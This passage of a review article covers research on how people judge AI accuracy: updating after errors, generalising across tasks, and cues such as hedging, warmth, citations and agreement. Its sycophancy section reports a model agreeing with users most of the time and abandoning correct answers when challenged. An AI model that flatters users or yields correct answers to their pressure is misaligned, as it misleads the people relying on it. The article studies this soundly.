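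The assistant's actual accuracy on the earlier task gives a better test, because it depended on the random order, not the participant's temperament. By this estimate, someone who had just seen the assistant get 90% right would start the next task with expectations only about 5 points higher than someone who had seen it get 30% right. Experience with one task therefore affects expectations about another, but much less than the headline figure suggests.

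*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) provides better evidence that people generalise too much. Its participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, and still expected this after seeing evidence to the contrary. In the formula, this means their $\rho$ stayed too high.

Experience with one system can also change what people believe about others. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson, Sachin and Schecter in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. In another experiment, by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general, and they generalised more from one AI to others than from one person to others. How sensible this is depends on what the systems have in common. Two chatbots that learned from much the same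 text may well share faults, so one's failure is some evidence about the other, but it is little evidence about a program that forecasts snow.

### Updating at half speed

To judge how fast participants learned within a task, Biswas and colleagues used the Beta-binomial model as their benchmark. The model requires a measure of how firmly each person holds their initial belief. The researchers therefore asked participants before each task what they would believe if the assistant's next answer turned out to be right, and what they would believe if it turned out to be wrong. Someone who answers 70% now, 73% after a right answer and 63% after a wrong one is treating their belief as if it rested on 9 earlier answers. The first answer they see should then change their belief $b$ by

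$$\frac{f-b}{n_0+1}$$

where $f$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $n_0$ is the number of earlier answers the belief counts for. An error should lower a belief of 70% by 0.70/10, or 7 points. On average, participants moved 0.52 times as far as the model prescribes, which here means a fall of about 3.6 points.

| Belief before | Assistant's answer | Bayesian change | Change at the measured rate |
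|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Right | +3 points | +1.6 points |
| 70% | Wrong | −7 points | −3.6 points |
| 90% | Right | +1 point | +0.5 points |
| 90% | Wrong | −9 points | −4.7 points |

The benchmark comes from participants' own predictions, so the result means they changed their minds about half as much as they had said they would. Their predictions were probably noisy, and noise in the benchmark tends to make the measured rate too low. Still, the rate stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 under several ways of handling participants whose predictions made no sense.

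The average also combines two very different kinds of response. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same data and found that participants left their estimate unchanged 67% of the time. When they did change it, they moved at 0.95 times the Bayesian rate. So a fall of 3.6 points may describe hardly anyone, because most people leave their estimate at 70% while a minority cut it by something like the full 7 points. This minority are not necessarily nearly ideal learners, since looking only at estimates that moved leaves out the weakest updates. Some people may also change their belief without changing their estimate, since someone whose belief has risen from 70% to 71% may not bother to move the slider.

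Participants who never changed an estimate in all 30 rounds were off by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a task. The others reduced their average error from 30.5 points to 21.1, or by about 31%. Even a perfect Bayesian whose initial belief carried as much weight as 9 observed answers would have reduced the error by only 53% in ten rounds.

### How slow learning fits with strong reactions to errors

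The finding that people underreact to errors may be compatible with algorithm aversion, in which people abandon a good algorithm after seeing it err. One reason is that an error should have more effect than a success when people expect a system to be right. Someone who changes their belief half as much as they should after each outcome keeps the same ratio between the two effects. If they believe the system is 90% accurate, one error can cancel nine successes and still have too little effect.

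People may also report their reactions to errors more often than their reactions to successes. In the reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues found that participants were more likely to change their estimate the more an outcome surprised them. Someone who believes a system is 90% accurate should raise that estimate by 1 point after a success, a change many people won't record, and lower it by 9 points after an error. Participants were also slightly more likely to change their estimate after a failure than after an equally surprising success. They may be more sensitive to failures, but the difference could also come from rounding, or from people near 100% having little room to raise their estimates.

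A small change in belief can reverse a choice. Suppose a user thinks the assistant is right 68% of the time and that she would be right 65% of the time. After one error, at the measured rate, her belief about the assistant falls to about 64.5%, and she takes over the task. Someone who observed only her choices would conclude that a single mistake had destroyed her trust. This may have happened in Dietvorst's experiments, although changes in belief didn't explain all of the participants' behavior.

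### Belief, self-confidence and the decision to delegate

Biswas and colleagues also estimated how belief in the assistant and self-confidence jointly affected the choice to let it answer. A 10-point increase in belief raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. For someone with a 50% chance of delegating, the increase in belief would raise that chance to 55%, and the increase in self-confidence would lower it to 46%. Biswas and colleagues write in their introduction that self-confidence had no effect once they accounted for belief, but their results show that its effect became stronger.

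Lee and Moray's rule that people subtract their self-confidence from their trust predicts effects of equal size in opposite directions. The two estimates, 1.92 for belief and −1.54 for self-confidence, are close enough in size to be compatible with it.

Both effects are surprisingly weak. Someone who only wanted correct answers would delegate whenever the assistant seemed more likely to be right than they were, so raising people's confidence in the assistant from 30% to 90% should take many of them from never delegating to always delegating. According to the estimates, a person who delegated half the time at 30% would delegate only 76% of the time at 90%. Perhaps some participants enjoyed answering, or didn't think of their confidence ratings as probabilities. Correcting people's beliefs about an assistant would only partly change how much they rely on it.

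### The human generalization function

Most users try a few questions and then decide what else to ask, without ever seeing thirty answers marked right or wrong. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) introduced the term **human generalization function** for how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly, given how it answered another.

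Researchers asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked whether this changed their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections and covered subjects from arithmetic to moral philosophy. In a pilot, most randomly chosen pairs of questions produced no change, so the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained a program to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, so that they could use more of those pairs in the next. They collected 18,972 judgements in total.

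They then tested how well several language models could predict when people would change their minds. The best was BERT, a small model from 2018, which they trained on the survey. Given both questions and whether the earlier one was answered correctly, BERT distinguished pairs that changed beliefs from pairs that did not with an AUC of 0.81. Using only the correctness of the earlier answer gave an AUC of 0.60, so people's generalisations follow regular patterns that depend on the content of the questions. BERT also predicted that beliefs would change more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

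Vafa and colleagues use an example to show why a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose for it. Model A can answer every arithmetic question but nothing else. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A's users learn that it can only do arithmetic and use it for nothing else. B's users see it succeed at multivariable calculus and conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they ask equal numbers of all three kinds of question, B is right only 67% of the time, while A is always right.

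This comparison leaves out that B's users also get twice as many right answers. Suppose a right answer is worth $1$ and a wrong one is worth $-L$. For each arithmetic question that A answers, B's users get two right answers and one wrong one, worth $2-L$ instead of $1$. They are worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. That is plausible for medical advice, but less so for birthday party ideas.

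Vafa and colleagues looked for the same effect in eight real models by comparing BERT's predictions of people's beliefs with the models' actual answers. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4 scored highest. When the stakes were so high that a user should want 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392. They conclude that larger models can create false confidence.

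The evidence for this is weaker than the ranking suggests. At the highest stakes, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong, and the eight models were within 1.3 percentage points of each other. The score is also an average over a model's errors, so it doesn't reflect how many there are. A model that makes few errors could score slightly worse than one that makes many, yet do much less harm. The example shows that a better model can mislead its users into worse results, but the comparison doesn't establish that GPT-4 did so.

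### Expecting what is hard for people to be hard for AI

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest that people generalise about AI as they do about students, assuming that it finds the same problems hard as people do. They call this **human projection**. When we judge a student, we assume that harder problems require more ability, so failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of weakness than failing a hard one. If a strong student solves 99% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 90% and 20%, the weak student is ten times as likely to fail an easy problem but less than three times as likely to fail a hard one.

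The experiment used 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. The version of ChatGPT available in August 2023 solved 82% of them, and did about as well on problems that people found hard as on those they found easy. Current models would solve nearly all of them, so the experiment is useful for understanding people's expectations but not for identifying where AI fails today.

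The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's performance expected it to be right 80% of the time, which almost matched its actual average. But they expected about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, when its actual accuracy hardly varied with difficulty. As the theory predicts, seeing one correct answer raised their estimates more if the problem was hard for people, and seeing one wrong answer lowered them more if it was easy.

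These expectations were wrong, but not obviously unreasonable for someone who had never seen ChatGPT do mathematics. A further experiment tested whether experience would correct them. In each of 60 rounds, participants assigned a problem to either a person or an AI and saw whether the one they chose solved it. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to assign only the hard problems to the AI.

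When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box" without human traits. The share who found the best policy was 55% with the chatbot and 73% with the black box. The two groups had only 59 and 58 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Using the AI for everything was also a small mistake, lowering scores by an average of 1.2 right answers out of 20.

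Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. They showed about 900 current or expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. The answers were equally useless, but some mistakes were understandable, such as advice on where to install a car seat for someone who had asked which brand to buy, while others were bizarre. Of the parents who saw the bizarre mistakes, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable ones. Few parents in either group actually used the chatbot: roughly 6 (1.3%) of those who saw the bizarre mistakes and 15 (3.3%) of those who saw the understandable ones.

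Human projection may also explain why Vafa's participants drew no conclusions from most pairs of questions. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that people see ability in mathematics as closely related to ability in physics but not in literature. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) extends the idea from factual questions to choices. It reports that people predict other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's, and tend to expect the AI to choose as they would themselves.

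*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found less support for projection. The researchers had 577 people watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. People who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid about 1 cent less than those who had seen errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

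This doesn't rule out projection. The margin of error allows for a difference of about 3 cents, which is as much as bids fell when errors rose from one to three. Errors on simple diagrams also slightly lowered people's expectations of AI in a questionnaire, so the kind of error may affect beliefs more than use. Anthis and colleagues suggest that a jagged pattern of abilities may not bother people if it is easy to learn. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty and then a summary of the results, which would have made the pattern easy to spot.

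The bids also suggest that people respond weakly to evidence. Someone who expected the success rate they had just seen to continue should have bid up to 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five. Average bids were 27 and 21 cents, a difference of 6 cents instead of 20. A smaller difference is partly reasonable, because ten diagrams are limited evidence and participants had to write their own instructions for the tool. But someone who gave their initial belief as much weight as 9 observations should still have bid about 10 cents less after five errors than after one.

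### Correcting a system's mistakes

Users often tell an AI system that it has made a mistake, and doing so may affect how accurate they think it is. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested this in three experiments with systems whose accuracy was fixed at 80%.

In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed 90 images in which a system had tried to mark every human face. Some participants only said whether the system was right, while others also corrected its errors by deleting and drawing boxes. Those who corrected errors were more likely to think that the system had got worse. According to the paper's abstract, correcting errors also lowered perceived accuracy and trust, but the difference in estimated accuracy fell just short of statistical significance, and there was no significant difference in trust. Telling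 participants that the system was learning from their feedback had no significant effect either.

The other two experiments used a system that classified passages as history or computer science and listed the words it based each decision on. Some participants edited these lists, but doing so did not significantly affect their trust in the system or their estimates of its accuracy.

Beliefs about the systems' accuracy changed over time in all three experiments, although the accuracy itself did not. Estimates fell between the first and last rounds for images and rose for text. A change in either direction can be a sign of learning, since estimates that start above or below 80% should move toward it. But many participants thought the systems themselves had changed. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that a missed face is an obvious error that people remember, whereas people can come to accept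 the words a system treats as important. Only the text system explained its decisions, which could equally account for the difference.

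## Experiments on how the wording of answers affects belief

In most of the experiments described so far, participants saw whether the system had been right, but chatbot users often don't. If the shopkeeper asks about an export rule she has never heard of, she can judge the answer only by features such as its length, how sure and friendly it sounds, whether it agrees with her, and whether it lists sources.

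A feature like this is evidence about accuracy only if it appears at different rates in right and wrong answers. Suppose that 80 of the assistant's 100 answers are right, and that it hedges, with phrases such as "I'm not certain", in 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. It then gives 16 hedged answers, of which 8 are right, and 84 unhedged answers, of which 72 are right. A hedge should lower the shopkeeper's confidence in an answer from 80% to 50%, and the absence of one should raise it to 86%. If the assistant hedged in 20% of both right and wrong answers, her confidence should stay at 80% whether or not an answer was hedged.

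### What people infer from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues compared language models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading the models' explanations. Each of the 301 participants read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was right. Some judged answers that GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 (older models from OpenAI and Google) gave to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Others judged GPT-4o's short answers to trivia questions.

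The researchers measured a model's own confidence using the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the letter it chose, relative to the other three. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true". Participants did not see these probabilities.

| Model | Whose confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination (AUC) |
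|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The model's | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| | People's, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| | People's, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | The model's | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| | People's, ordinary explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| | People's, matched wording | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | The model's | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| | People's, ordinary explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| | People's, matched wording | 0.111 | 0.689 |

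Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between people's calibration error and the model's the **calibration gap**, and the corresponding difference in AUC the **discrimination gap**. With ordinary explanations, the discrimination gap was large for all three models. The calibration gap was large for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, mostly because people overestimated these models' accuracy, but it was only 0.024 for GPT-4o. This could be because GPT-4o was a better model or because trivia questions are easier to judge.

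The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. The researchers picked questions so that the models' confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, which made some of the sets unusually hard. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the chosen trivia questions, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they came from. Someone who knew GPT-4o's usual accuracy on such questions would therefore have seemed to overestimate it by 22 points. But this can't explain the result for PaLM2, which did about as well on the chosen questions (50%) as on the full collection (51%). It also doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

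People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Among those who judged GPT-3.5's answers, participants who rated their expertise above 50% had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The explanations gave people little help in judging the answers. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues told the model which answer it had given and asked it to explain that answer, even when its confidence had been low. They suggest that once a model has given an answer, it tends to continue with text that supports it. They suggest that training may also contribute, because developers train models on people's preferences and people prefer long, detailed explanations. If the first cause is the main one, people might judge answers better when models reason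 before answering.

### Longer and surer answers

In a second set of experiments, 179 of the participants saw answers in nine styles. Each style combined a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer with a long explanation, a short one or none. The researchers assigned the styles regardless of whether the answer was right.

People were more confident in an answer when its wording was surer and when its explanation was longer. A typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while a short one had 24 to 34 and a bare statement of certainty had 9. The extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statement.

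Length may be a reasonable sign of knowledge in people, because someone who knows little about a subject soon runs out of things to say, whereas a language model can write a hundred plausible words about almost anything. But the researchers set the length of the answers themselves, so the experiment can't show whether longer answers are more often right in ordinary use.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

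Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They reused the second set of judgements, keeping only those in which the wording already matched. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" when its confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that.

With matched wording, the discrimination gap shrank by 65% for GPT-3.5, 51% for GPT-4o and 35% for PaLM2 (see table). For GPT-4o, people's calibration error fell below the model's.

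These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. When they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649, which would close only 37% of the gap. However, the participants also saw many explanations whose wording didn't match the model's confidence. People might learn to pay more attention to hedges if they used a system whose hedges always matched its confidence. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, and matched wording again improved both measures.

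Better discrimination did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording helped them recognise a doubtful answer, but they had no better answer to replace it with. The shopkeeper could gain more from matched wording because she can ask her accountant about the doubtful answers.

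All three models are several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current ones. The results are therefore better evidence of how people read explanations than of how well today's models convey doubt.

### Whether current models' stated confidence tracks their accuracy

Matching an answer's wording to a model's confidence helps only if that confidence indicates how likely the answer is to be correct. In 2025, models' stated confidence was still less accurate than people's. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that people answered 66% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and thought they had answered 70% correctly. Models with similar accuracy overestimated it by much more.

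Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked leading models to state their confidence in answers to multiple-choice questions, and graded them by the Brier score:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability that answer $i$ is right, and $y_i$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and good calibration and good discrimination both lower the score. In the earlier example of three people who judged 100 answers, Ana and Ben were both perfectly calibrated, but Ben scored 0.13 to Ana's 0.16 because he could partly tell right answers from wrong ones.

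Two models had lower Brier scores than the human tester. A single tester is weak evidence of how the models compare with people in general, but the result shows that the best models' stated confidence can be informative. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer generally did better, though newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, give more nuanced confidence estimates.

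Estimates that are good on average can still be poor on some subjects, as the errors on dates and times mentioned earlier show. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, models' internal probabilities correspond to accuracy better than the confidence they state, though the research it cites for this dates from 2023.

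These tests prompt a model for a numerical confidence estimate, which most users never do. Users read ordinary prose, which may or may not indicate uncertainty. A model could give well-calibrated percentages when prompted and still write with equal assurance about claims it gives 60% and 95% confidence.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, covers doubts that nobody has asked about. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values in October 2026. One of them is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

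The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a separate rule, "Express uncertainty". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists it as a guideline, which ranked it below the rules against lying and sycophancy. His later article, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), describes guidelines as weak defaults that context can override without an explicit instruction. Under the 2025 ranking, a request for a one-word answer might therefore have been enough for the model to drop a hedge.

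The Model Spec describes what OpenAI aims for. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, quotes the company's statement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". To find out whether users can rely on the models' hedges, researchers would have to compare the accuracy of hedged and unhedged answers to ordinary questions.

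### When an answer is always available

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit to not knowing something when a chatbot offers an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from the language model Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that it almost always got wrong.

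In the first four experiments, participants with access to the AI decided whether to ask it. In the fifth, its advice appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
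|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. It also made people much more confident. In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 without money at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 with it. The drop in "I don't know" answers doesn't fully explain the increase. Even if everyone who declined to answer had reported zero confidence, average confidence in actual answers without AI or money at stake would have been only about 36.

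Participants with AI also gave fewer correct answers in total, even though they attempted more questions. Some of them must therefore have wrongly answered questions they would have got right without the AI.

People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. In experiment 3, they asked the AI about an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer more often, and gave more correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would encourage "I don't know" answers less when AI was available, but they found no significant difference. Participants with access to AI and money at stake still declined far less often than those with neither.

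### Whether following the AI was unreasonable

When nothing was at stake, a wrong answer was no worse than "I don't know", so participants had no reason to decline. With money at stake, they should have answered whenever they thought they had more than a 50% chance of being right. Those with AI had an average confidence of 73.5 in experiment 2, so answering generally made sense given what they believed, but they were overconfident. Participants without AI also answered too often. They attempted 79% of the questions and got 33% of all questions right, so only about 42% of their attempts succeeded, and on average they lost money.

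The high confidence also doesn't prove that participants were careless. They didn't know which model they were using, and their experience of chatbots probably came from easier questions. When the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Participants therefore had some reason to assume that a chatbot would know the answers, even though this one didn't.

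The design also can't show whether access to AI makes people more or less accurate overall, because the AI was almost always wrong. Suppose participants followed it on 80% of the questions and it was never right. Their correct answers, which averaged 9.2% of all questions when no money was at stake, would then all have come from the other 20%. If they had followed the AI just as often but it had been right 23% of the time, they would have done about as well as people without AI, who averaged 27.5%. If it had been right 90% of the time, they would have answered about 81% of the questions correctly, and saying "I don't know" less often would mostly have been an improvement.

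The experiments show that people can become confident in an answer merely because a chatbot supplied it. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that fluent wording partly explains this, but they didn't vary the wording, so people may have been confident only because they expected chatbots to be accurate. Getting an answer from a system is evidence that the answer is accurate only if the system sometimes declines to answer, and declines more often when it would be wrong.

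### Warmth and the decision to check

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) varied a chatbot's tone in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions along with the chatbot's answers, which were right half the time. Some people saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers written warmly, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" Participants could search the web or use other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

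Warmth about doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer, enough to raise a 50% chance of agreeing to 67%. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large, but neither it nor the effect on all answers together was quite statistically significant. Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy or on checking. These results are weak evidence that warmth increases agreement, and no evidence that the increase is larger for wrong answers. If developers give a chatbot a warm style for every answer, users can't use its warmth to judge which answers to doubt.

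Whether people checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the answer. Eighty-two participants visited a website other than an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Participants were no more likely to visit one when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, though checking still gave them a chance of catching errors.

People who trusted chatbots more visited fewer websites. This fits the assumption that trust reduces checking, but Yazan and colleagues measured trust at the end of the experiment, so some participants may have reported low trust because their checks had uncovered errors. More trusting participants were more often right when the chatbot was right and less often right when it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out because half the chatbot's answers were wrong. With a more accurate chatbot, more trusting participants would have been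 right more often overall than less trusting ones.

Consulting other AI tools predicted more accurate answers, but visiting ordinary websites did not. Web searches may still be useful for checking answers to other questions. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions that chatbots tend to get wrong, often because online sources conflict, so a quick search could mislead people in the same way.

### Agreement with the user

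A chatbot's agreement should reassure a user only if the chatbot would have disagreed had she been wrong. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no tax questions, the shopkeeper gets 60 right and the chatbot 80, and the answers they agree on are right 86% of the time. If she states her opinion first and the chatbot adopts it in half the cases where it would have disagreed, they agree on 78 questions, but only 54 of those answers (69%) are right. If the chatbot always adopts her opinion, the answers they agree on are right 60% of the time, the same as hers alone, so its agreement is no evidence that she is right.

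**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured it in GPT-5.4-mini and tested how people react to it. With no special instructions, the model agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one set of questions. This fell to 54.8% when its instructions put accuracy first and rose to 89.5% when they put agreement first. In another test, simulated users repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. The model was right 59.6% of the time with no special instructions, 81.9% with the accuracy-first instructions, and 8.7% with the agreement-first ones.

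About 400 people then used one of these versions, or a mildly agreeable one, to discuss policy questions or improve emails they had written. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. But the two agreeable versions were no more popular than the ordinary one. The accuracy-first version was more likely than the ordinary one to leave people less sure of their opinions, although no version was significantly more likely to change those opinions.

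These participants discussed whether to ban single-use plastics and had no correct answers to check against, so they couldn't see that the accuracy-first version was more accurate. The study shows that people can give lower ratings to a system that is more reliable on other tasks, but not that they would still do so after seeing both systems' errors.

Other experiments also found that agreeing with users can raise their trust. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people had more confidence in a sycophantic model's ability and reliability, and thought it more moral. They rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), an experiment with 224 people, found that the effect depends on tone. People trusted a chatbot with a neutral manner more when it adopted their opinion, but when a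 chatbot was complimentary, adopting their opinion made it seem less authentic and lowered their trust.

This may help explain why Naveed and Fain found no benefit from extra sycophancy. Their ordinary model already agreed with people most of the time, and more agreement may have started to look insincere. But people who notice flattery are judging the chatbot's manner, and they may still not know whether its answer is right.

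### Displayed sources

Users can check sources, unlike the other cues. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether people trust an answer more merely because it cites sources. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted the answers. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some participants saw links to relevant pages, and others saw links the researchers took at random from other people's questions.

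Citations raised trust in answers even when they were random, though random citations raised it less than relevant ones. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The analysis compared these groups as if all 3,040 ratings were independent, although each person gave about ten, so the evidence is weaker than the statistics suggest.

The citations in this experiment were weak evidence of accuracy. The researchers took the chatbot's answer, then searched the web for related pages and attached the links. The chatbot hadn't based its answer on even the relevant pages, so adding them couldn't make it more accurate. Citations can be more informative when a system finds the pages first and bases its answer on them, but only if the pages are reliable and support the answer.

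It might still be reasonable to trust an answer with a citation more, if other people would notice and report a false one. But these participants checked the citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and 58% of those who saw citations never checked one. They had less trust in the answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that people check when they have doubts, but seeing an irrelevant link could also have caused the doubts.

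Checking answers was much more common in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues than in Ding's, with two-fifths of participants visiting a website for every question. Yazan's participants were given hard questions, a search button next to each answer and a small payment for being right. Ding's participants asked whatever they liked and received the same two dollars however carefully they read the answers.

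## Trials of ways to correct misplaced trust

Researchers have tried to correct misplaced trust in three main ways. The first is to tell people how often a system is right overall. The second is to help them judge a particular output, for example by providing explanations or sources. The third is to get them to put more effort into checking, for example by having them answer a question before they see the system's advice.

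### What a successful trial would show

Suppose the shopkeeper follows 90% of her assistant's answers, whether they are right or wrong. Out of 100 answers, she accepts 72 of the 80 right ones and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. A warning message then makes her reject half of these answers at random, so she accepts 36 right ones and 9 wrong ones. She is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and she has given up 36 right answers to avoid 9 wrong ones. But a researcher who counted only the wrong answers she accepted would report that the warning had halved over-reliance. A remedy that led her to accept all 72 right answers and only 9 wrong ones would have improved her discrimination.

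To distinguish these outcomes, researchers must report how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. The gap between the two rates is a simple measure of discrimination. It is zero for the shopkeeper before and after the warning, and 45 points with the better remedy. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a common alternative, the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their answer to match the AI's. On its own, it shows only whether people rely on the AI more or less than before.

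### Telling people how reliable a system is

A published average accuracy can't tell people which outputs to doubt, but separate figures for different conditions can help.

*Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested a display of this kind. Seventy people used a simulated drone to look for potholes at 24 points along a route. At each point, they could accept the drone's automatic inspection or check the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 88% of the time in good weather but only 50% in a thunderstorm. In a separate test, people checking the pictures themselves were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in a thunderstorm, so the best policy was to use the automatic inspection in good weather and check the pictures themselves in the storm. An indicator always showed the automatic inspection's current reliability,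 and participants never learned which inspections had been right.

The indicator alone had little effect on people who started in good weather. They inspected by hand 23% of the time before the storm and 28% during it. Other participants also saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea" if they kept choosing the worse method. They inspected by hand 19% of the time before the storm, 50% during it and 22% afterwards.

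The message did more than lower reliance, since people went back to automatic inspection when the weather improved. But the program had already determined which method was better, so participants could do better by following the message without getting better at judging the drone. Even with the message, they left half of the inspections in the storm to a system that was no better than chance. Some may have understood the indicator but preferred to avoid the extra work of manual inspection. The two groups had only 17 and 18 members, and Okamura and Yamada tested for changes within each group instead of comparing the groups directly.

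This method also requires a program that can identify when the system is unreliable. That is feasible when reliability depends on the weather, but much harder when it depends on which tax question someone asks.

### Explaining an output

An explanation can help people tell right outputs from wrong ones if the wrong ones come with visibly worse explanations. By 2020, many studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone did better than people using its help. In one, people detected fake reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that makes people follow such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them spot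 its errors.

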